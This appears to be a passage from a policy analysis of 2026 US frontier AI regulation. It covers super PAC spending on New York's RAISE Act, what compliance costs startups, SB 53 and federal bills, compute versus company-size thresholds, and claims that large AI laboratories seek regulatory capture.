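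Anthropic and other donors back a rival network, Public First. The table compares the two networks, using figures from CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) and Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

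| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, at least $20 million, which the group may not spend on elections; Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, $1 million |
| Money raised | More than $140 million by spring 2026 | $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
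| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Main aim | Light regulation and one national standard in place of state laws | Stronger safeguards, and state laws until Congress passes a comprehensive one |

Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans together gave $75 million to the super PAC Leading the Future, more than half of what it had raised by the spring. The Brockmans had been expected to give another $25 million, but in June 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told the company's staff that he and his wife had no plans to do so and that the super PAC had become a distraction (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. Some of its employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC.

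Leading the Future chose Bores, the RAISE Act's author, as its first target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. He told NOTUS that for the donors $100 million was "just a [venture capital] investment", since the returns could be trillions (*The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*). He came second to Micah Lasher in the June 2026 Democratic primary (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*, 2026). Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence that voters disliked the RAISE Act.

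In July, Vlasto denied to CNBC that Leading the Future opposed state laws and cited the group's support for the RAISE Act as proof. By then, Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken the act's reporting duties and cut its penalties. According to CNBC, Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had wanted the stronger version.

The campaign against the stronger, pre-amendment version of New York's act appears to have used startups to shield large developers. Its main backers, chiefly through the American Innovators Network, had described the act as a danger to startups, although the text already spared ordinary startups. The network had asked for a veto rather than a wider exemption. Most of the relief in the amendments went to large developers, yet Leading the Future then supported the law and the network welcomed the changes.

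Part of it has innocent explanations. The amended act is close to California's, and both groups had asked for consistent rules. The revenue threshold did help a few laboratories with little income. Leading the Future openly campaigned for light regulation, so it had less need than the network to hide behind startups. Its launch announcement covered innovation, China and the benefits of AI.

The spending on the primary is harder to explain as help for startups. New York's law was settled by the time people voted, so the result could not change any startup's duties under it. Bores was running for a seat in Congress, where he might have written a federal law, and his defeat could discourage other candidates from taking up AI policy. Brad Carson, who founded Public First, told NOTUS he didn't want politicians to fear that "the Death Star" would turn up and destroy them for engaging with AI policy.

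Carson's side also has wealthy funders with interests of their own. Anthropic, for example, sells frontier models and already publishes safety reports, so it might welcome a law that makes its competitors publish them too. Public First's nonprofit arm does not have to name its donors and mostly does not, whereas Leading the Future's largest donors appear in federal filings. Sledge calculated from those filings that the two networks spent a combined $21.3 million on Bores, slightly less than the sum of the figures in the table. By either total, the safety side spent nearly twice as much on him as its opponents did.

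### What founders say for themselves

The American Innovators Network's *Protecting California's Little Tech Innovators* points out that startups have no lawyers or lobbyists ready to respond to a new bill. This lack is the best reason for groups like the network and Engine to exist, but it also makes it hard to find out what founders think without going through someone who already has a position.

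The best cost figures come from Engine's research on privacy laws. Startups told Engine that they had spent between $100,000 and more than $300,000 on compliance, and that each additional state's law added $15,000 to $60,000. Engine estimated that the average young startup spends $55,000 a month in total, so one more state's law would cost it about as much as it spends in a week to a month. More than 60 startups then signed a letter asking Congress for a single privacy law. The founders knew these costs firsthand, but the costs came from privacy laws that applied to their companies, and frontier AI rules mostly don't.

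In a US Chamber of Commerce poll, according to Retail Dive, 65% of small business owners worried about the compliance and litigation costs of differing state laws "on privacy, AI and technology", up 14 points from 2024. The poll covered small businesses in general, few of which train AI models. The question also combined three subjects, so an owner who worried only about privacy law would have counted towards the 65%.

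Engine's *AI policy impacts startup competitiveness* quotes founders by name, including Laura Truncellito, whose company matches job seekers with employers. It tells founders to watch state proposals, including rules on AI in "consequential decisions", which could well cover a hiring tool. Those rules have nothing to do with training runs of 10^26 operations. Engine writes elsewhere that it hears "a wide range of positions" from founders. Transformer noted that some startups backed the RAISE Act.

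None of these surveys and letters included a question for founders about a frontier AI rule. A better survey would use a random sample of founders from a list not compiled by an advocacy group. Researchers would describe a law such as SB 53 to all of them but explain its thresholds to only half, then ask everyone what they would do differently because of the law. If only the founders who hadn't been told the thresholds were worried, the worry would have come from a misunderstanding. If founders who knew the thresholds were still worried and could name a supplier they expected to lose, legislators would have the evidence of indirect harm that has so far been missing.

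### What funding can show about a claim

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that a bill would make Meta stop publishing open models. A researcher with no stake in the bill warns that it would. If this researcher would give the warning 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the legislator should raise the estimate to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%.

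Now suppose the warning comes from a lobbyist paid by Meta who would give it 90% of the time whether or not it is true. The probability that it is true is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.63), which is still 30%, so the warning isn't evidence for or against the claim. The legislator would need evidence about Meta or the bill to go below 30%.

Funding therefore matters most for predictions that outsiders can't check, such as what a supplier will do or why a founder will leave the state, and least for claims that anyone can check against a bill's text. The American Innovators Network's claim that the RAISE Act would eventually cover every startup is false regardless of who funds the group. Google's funding of Engine doesn't make Engine's argument about startups that depend on larger suppliers any less plausible.

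A speaker's interests can also make a claim more persuasive. Engine's support for net neutrality was more convincing because one of its donors was lukewarm about the policy. A large developer's support for a rule it must follow itself is also more convincing, provided the rule doesn't burden its rivals more. By the same reasoning, a16z would be most convincing on startups if it asked for an exemption that helped them and left OpenAI's duties in place.

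## Laws in force and federal bills in 2026: who is covered, what it costs and where the line should sit

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The best-known compliance dispute of its first months began in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The duty to follow a published framework applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a startup could not have faced the same accusation.

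The public record is still limited. Developers report safety incidents to the state in confidence, and California's emergency services office will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027. A small company's report on a new frontier model would appear on the company's website, where opponents of the law could find and cite it, but no such startup has featured in the public debate.

Magic, a coding startup with about two dozen employees, published a safety policy in 2024, before any law required one. The policy listed dangerous capabilities that Magic would test for as its models improved. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later counted Magic among twelve companies with such policies, most of them giants like Google and Microsoft. Magic had raised several hundred million dollars, and writing a policy costs much less than running the tests it promises. But if a company with two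 dozen employees could write one, the paperwork alone is unlikely to ruin a company that can afford to build a frontier model.

### What compliance costs

Published estimates of the cost are rough. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, asked several language models to read the RAISE Act as a compliance officer would and estimate the hours of work. The estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, or about one full-time employee. At $200 an hour, that is $214,000 to $562,000. No company's accounts support these figures, and they predate the amendment that cut the act's duties.

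Estimating the cost from staffing gives a larger number. Suppose a company above the revenue threshold employs ten people, at $400,000 a year each, to work on its framework, risk reports and incident procedures, and pays $1 million a year for an outside evaluation. The total of $5 million is 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. Fixed costs therefore weigh more heavily on smaller companies in frontier AI too, but only among those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

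The largest laboratories already do most of this work, so a law adds less to their costs than to those of a mid-sized competitor that had planned to test less. This difference is relevant to the suspicion that the largest laboratories want such laws.

### How many models have crossed the thresholds

In August 2024, a16z forecast that SB 1047's thresholds would soon apply to many startups. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but far fewer had reached 10^26, the bill's threshold for new models. The first widely believed to have reached it was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025.

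So a16z correctly predicted that training runs would keep growing, but it was wrong about who would pay for them. xAI was not a small developer, and even the lower threshold of 10^25 had covered few companies that anyone would call small. Epoch's list included Mistral and the American chatbot company Inflection, but Inflection had raised $1.3 billion in a single round.

Fixed thresholds will cover more models over time. The researchers Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in April 2025 that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. The number of developers should grow more slowly, because one large company can release several models a year.

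All such counts rely on outside estimates, because most developers don't publish their training compute. Kaplan (2026), who knows the true figures for Claude models as Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates for them have typically been too high. Some models on the public lists may never have crossed the threshold.

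### Illinois and California's second round

Illinois now also has a frontier law, SB 315. Bommasani and colleagues noted that in 2025 legislators there were considering a bill that would have required frontier companies to publish safety protocols and undergo an outside audit every year. An audit has a much larger fixed cost than a short report, so for a laboratory with a very large model and few staff, a revenue threshold matters more for an audit requirement than for a reporting requirement.

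A startup without a frontier model may spend an hour with a lawyer to confirm that the third state law, like the first two, doesn't apply to it. This check costs less if the states use the same definitions.

California Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing in 2026, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and is meant to stop unregistered auditors from selling the audits it covers.

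These laws could directly affect small organisations that test frontier models. These include nonprofits and startups with a few dozen staff, which would have to qualify and register before they could work. Lobbyists for Little Tech have talked much more about model developers, hardly any of which are small.

### Three federal proposals

The Great American AI Act started as a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. It would override state laws on AI development for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in gross revenue the year before, would have to publish a safety framework covering how they judge catastrophic risk, protect model parameters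 and respond to incidents.

The law firm McGuireWoods told clients that many organisations were probably overestimating the draft's importance for their daily work, since its binding duties would affect relatively few leading developers. The firm added that Congress could still extend those duties to smaller companies. The warning is fair, but it is a weak reason to oppose the text as written.

Fines could reach $1 million a day. A company with just over $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would take nearly three quarters of its revenue for as long as the violation lasted. A company with $50 billion would lose 0.7%. New York's fixed fines had the same problem, and a cap set as a share of revenue would fix it without weakening the law for larger companies.

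The draft would also require developers of the frontier models it covers to give the maintainers of critical open-source software, many of whom are volunteers, controlled access to those models so that they could find and fix security flaws. It would allow a federal agency to pay the maintainers grants. If Congress dropped the whole bill on behalf of open source, maintainers would lose both the access and the grants.

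On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which grew out of the draft. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a threshold of more than 10^26 operations and duties that increase with the developer's size. Large frontier developers would publish frameworks, and the very largest would also have to hire licensed outside verifiers. The Commerce Department could adjust the thresholds by rule.

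That last power raises again a concern that was justified under SB 1047. But at late November 2026 compute rental prices, the department would have to lower the compute threshold about twentyfold before it covered a $10 million training run, and the startup doing that run would then fall in the lowest tier. Congress could remove the remaining risk by setting a minimum company size in the statute.

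Trahan released an updated version in November that would set a federal floor and add a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). A Senate bill from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was still in preparation in September, and sources said it was the only one with a chance before 2027 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

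Anthropic wrote the third proposal. On 16 October, Politico published the confidential draft, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that under the draft the Commerce Department could block a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. Evaluators would register with the department, and the laboratories they evaluated could pay them.

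Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the bill would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. He quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". Licensing would make it harder to compete that way, but it would cost a small evaluator more than a big accounting firm. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, suggests public funding for new evaluators, which would be a better way to protect small ones than dropping the standards.

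### Whether 10^25 operations would catch startups

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, attacked Anthropic's draft bill the day after it leaked. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The dispute centres on the threshold of 10^25 operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November Sacks argued that this threshold would impose costs on smaller developers that richer rivals could absorb more easily. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the threshold at about a hundredth of the computation used for the leading models.

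If compute alone decided who was covered, he would have a point. A training run of 10^25 operations cost $20 million to $29 million in late November, which a well-funded startup can pay. A startup can also reach that amount of compute by building on someone else's model. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that in July Sacks named two American companies, the coding startup Cursor and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines, that had trained the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5 further on their own data.

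Cursor, one such company, may have passed the threshold. It built its model on Kimi K2.5, which uses 32 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that training took about 6 × 10^24 operations. A Cursor employee said in March 2026 that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used for the finished model. That would put the total at roughly 2.3 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the threshold.

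But Anthropic's June framework covers a developer only if it also has more than $500 million a year in AI revenue, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company spokesperson told reporters that the leaked draft bill "represents the proposals" in the framework, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, called the draft a translation of the framework into legislative language, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

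Cimino also said that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, so the size test may not have survived the drafting. If it did, Sacks's claim is wrong for startups. A company that spent $30 million on a model and earned $50 million a year would be exempt, because it would be below both the revenue and research thresholds. Cursor would be covered, but its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion by November 2025.

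The size test matters even more for fine-tuners. Anthropic's framework applies to companies that "develop AI models requiring more than" 10^25 operations, but it doesn't explain whether someone who fine-tunes a larger open model has developed one. Under that wording, only the revenue and research figures clearly protect a hobbyist who spends $2 on a fine-tune. California's SB 53 avoids the problem because its test is based on how much computing the developer itself used. A bill based on the framework should include the same condition.

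The same ambiguity supports a better version of Sacks's claim. Many established software companies earn, or soon will earn, more than $500 million a year from AI products, and some of them fine-tune very large open models. A careless definition could "eventually" cover much of Silicon Valley by revenue. These companies may have a reasonable complaint about the drafting, but they are public companies with legal departments, not startups.

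Sacks could also have pointed to the framework's yearly review, in which an agency would reconsider who is covered. Anthropic wants legal safeguards against overbroad use of such powers, but a startup has no guarantee that the $500 million figure will last.

### Frontier models below the compute threshold

Sacks's comparison with the frontier has a second weakness. Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. A threshold of 10^25 is therefore more than a tenth of the compute used to train many Claude models, though it would look absurdly low if the leading models took about 10^27 operations.

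The figures include the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the post, thinks Anthropic's largest models probably did pass 10^26, which would make the company a frontier developer under SB 53. But the law requires a report only for each new frontier model, so most of the year's Claude releases would not need one.

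A rival could go further and keep every model under 10^26. It could then earn $10 billion a year and sell one of the best models in the world without having any duties under SB 53. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, it called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" but warned that it might miss some powerful models.

Kaplan explains that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing to the recent growth in AI ability. If better algorithms cut the operations needed threefold each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 after about 25 months. With a sixfold cut each year, the same drop would take about 15 months. A compute threshold that fell at the same rate would soon cover companies with $10 million to spend.

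Some researchers would measure the model instead. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that laboratories adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, and Kaplan's article is a reply. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −log *p* over the tokens in the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of *e*^2, or about 7.4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely options.

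A loss limit would catch a model that reached the same ability with fewer operations. But Kaplan points out that loss measures only the first stage of training, not the reinforcement learning that later teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. Pachocki and Kaplan are discussing voluntary limits for the largest laboratories, where that gap may be manageable. As a legal threshold, a fixed loss would have the same fault as SB 1047's performance test and would eventually cover startups.

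Anthropic's framework suggests that lawmakers might later add a threshold based on capabilities, which makes sense because dangerous models may get cheaper to train. That too would bring back the performance test in some form. If the test applied only to companies above the size threshold, it wouldn't affect startups, but the law also wouldn't cover a small company that had built a dangerous model.

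### Regulating companies instead of models

In 2025 Dean Ball, the early critic of SB 1047, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for entity-based regulation in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It would apply rules based on features of the company, such as its spending on AI research and development, rather than the number of computing operations used to train a single model. They suggested a spending threshold of around $1 billion a year.

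A company above the spending threshold can't avoid the rules by training its best model more efficiently. Its duties can also cover risks that aren't tied to a single model, such as staff misusing unreleased systems or theft of its methods. A startup can tell from its own budget that it is exempt, without predicting how well its model will perform.

The table applies four possible tests to six invented developers. The SB 53 column refers to the heavier duties.

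| Developer | SB 53: over 10^26 and over $500 million in revenue | Over 10^25 alone | Anthropic's framework: over 10^25 and a size test | Over $1 billion in AI research alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University with a 6 × 10^24 model | No | No | No | No |
| Startup with a 2 × 10^25 model, $50 million in revenue and $100 million in research | No | Yes | No | No |
| Coding company with a 2 × 10^25 model, $1 billion in revenue and $400 million in research | No | Yes | Yes | No |
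| Laboratory with a 2 × 10^26 model, no revenue and $1.5 billion in research | No, only the lighter ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large laboratory with no model above 8 × 10^25, $10 billion in revenue and $8 billion in research | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retailer with small models and $2 billion in AI research | No | No | No | Yes |

Only a 10^25 compute threshold with no other conditions covers the startup. SB 53 does not, but it also misses the large laboratory with efficient models and places only light duties on the laboratory without revenue. Anthropic's combination of tests covers both laboratories because a company can qualify through its research budget. Under it, a laboratory like Safe Superintelligence would no longer benefit from having little revenue once it spent more than $1 billion a year.

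A spending test alone would cover the retailer, which is the objection Bommasani and colleagues raised against measures of company size. Adding a low compute threshold excludes most such cases.

The objection about small companies with dangerous models is harder to answer. DeepSeek's whole research budget was certainly larger than the few million dollars it reported for training V3, but a company could do important work for well under $1 billion a year. backslashN worries that unmonitored computing power may soon be enough to build dangerous models, if it isn't already. Entity-based regulation helps while only the first companies can build such models, but does little once others catch up.

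Lawmakers could close part of that gap by keeping SB 53's lower tier. If every developer above 10^25 operations had to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents, the startup in the table would spend perhaps a few days a year complying. This new burden on small developers would be defensible only if the duties stayed that light, which would rule out a yearly audit.

Spending is also easier to disguise than revenue. Private companies don't publish their research budgets, and accountants can disagree about whether a data centre that both trains models and serves customers counts as research. A law would need to require companies near the threshold to report their spending, and to include their affiliates' spending in the total, as SB 53 does with revenue. An entity's duties also don't pass to others who modify its open-weight model after release, so a small company that later makes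 the model dangerous may remain outside the law.

Another way to keep the number of covered models fairly steady could be to cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that this threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028. Startups would benefit because the threshold would rise as the leading developers trained larger models. The drawback is that a model counted as dangerous one year could become exempt the next because another developer had trained a bigger one.

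### The charge that large laboratories want rules for their rivals

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. George Stigler argued in 1971 that firms often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction from AI because they would rather not compete with open source. The same month, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry".

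They could point to a proposal from May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. A company that needs permission to enter a market has to hire lawyers and wait while incumbents are already selling. Altman also asked senators to spare smaller companies and open source, but a capability threshold can cover cheaper models every year. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had an interest, since it gave its models away and wanted to keep doing so.

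OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, although the theory predicts that the largest laboratories should have welcomed it. These companies mostly acted as if they expected regulation to cost them money. OpenAI's president later helped fund a campaign for light regulation. In 2023 OpenAI had lobbied the EU to soften parts of the AI Act that would have applied to its own models.

Anthropic is the difficult case because it has kept asking for rules. In October 2025 Sacks accused it of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state rules he thought were damaging startups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that startups were among the company's most important customers, that harming them would make no sense, and that SB 53 exempted companies below $500 million in revenue.

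The point about customers is weaker than he suggested, because Cursor buys Claude and also competes with Anthropic's own coding tool. A lab can want thousands of startups to build on its models and still hope that none of them becomes able to replace those models.

Anthropic's record on exemptions is better evidence. In *The need for transparency in frontier AI* (July 2025), it suggested exempting developers below about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending, and asked startups what the figures should be. It then backed SB 53, which set the revenue threshold at $500 million, and kept that figure in its 2026 framework. It also lowered its proposed compute threshold to 10^25, which covers more of its own models than the FRONTIER Act's 10^26 would. The framework would also scale penalties with global revenue, which protects the mid-sized competitors that a capture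 strategy would target.

Safety advocates accused Anthropic of nearly the opposite fault in October. Mowshowitz thought the draft's weak power to block models made it look as if Anthropic was putting its business interests first. He may be right, but a rule that is too lenient on every large developer doesn't keep small ones out.

Sacks's strongest evidence concerns open models. He said in July that calling Chinese open models tainted by stolen intellectual property would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open source, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". Unlike most people who warn of indirect harm, he could name the supplier and the startups depending on it. Anthropic's product does become less attractive when a free model is nearly as good.

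Sacks didn't name a provision that would take Kimi away from Cursor. The June framework doesn't forbid anyone to build on a Chinese model. It would create channels for large developers to report distillation attacks to the government and to each other, which serves their commercial interests as well as security. Open developers have a more serious problem with a remedy it suggests for extreme cases, which would let an agency require a company to restrict access to a model already in use. Anthropic can do that on its own servers, but a large company that had published its model's parameters could not. An amendment could limit the remedy to copies that the developer controls, as California's legislators did with SB 1047's shutdown duty. Anthropic's response to a request for that amendment would be a fairer test of Sacks's charge than its exemptions for startups, which require little sacrifice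 from it.
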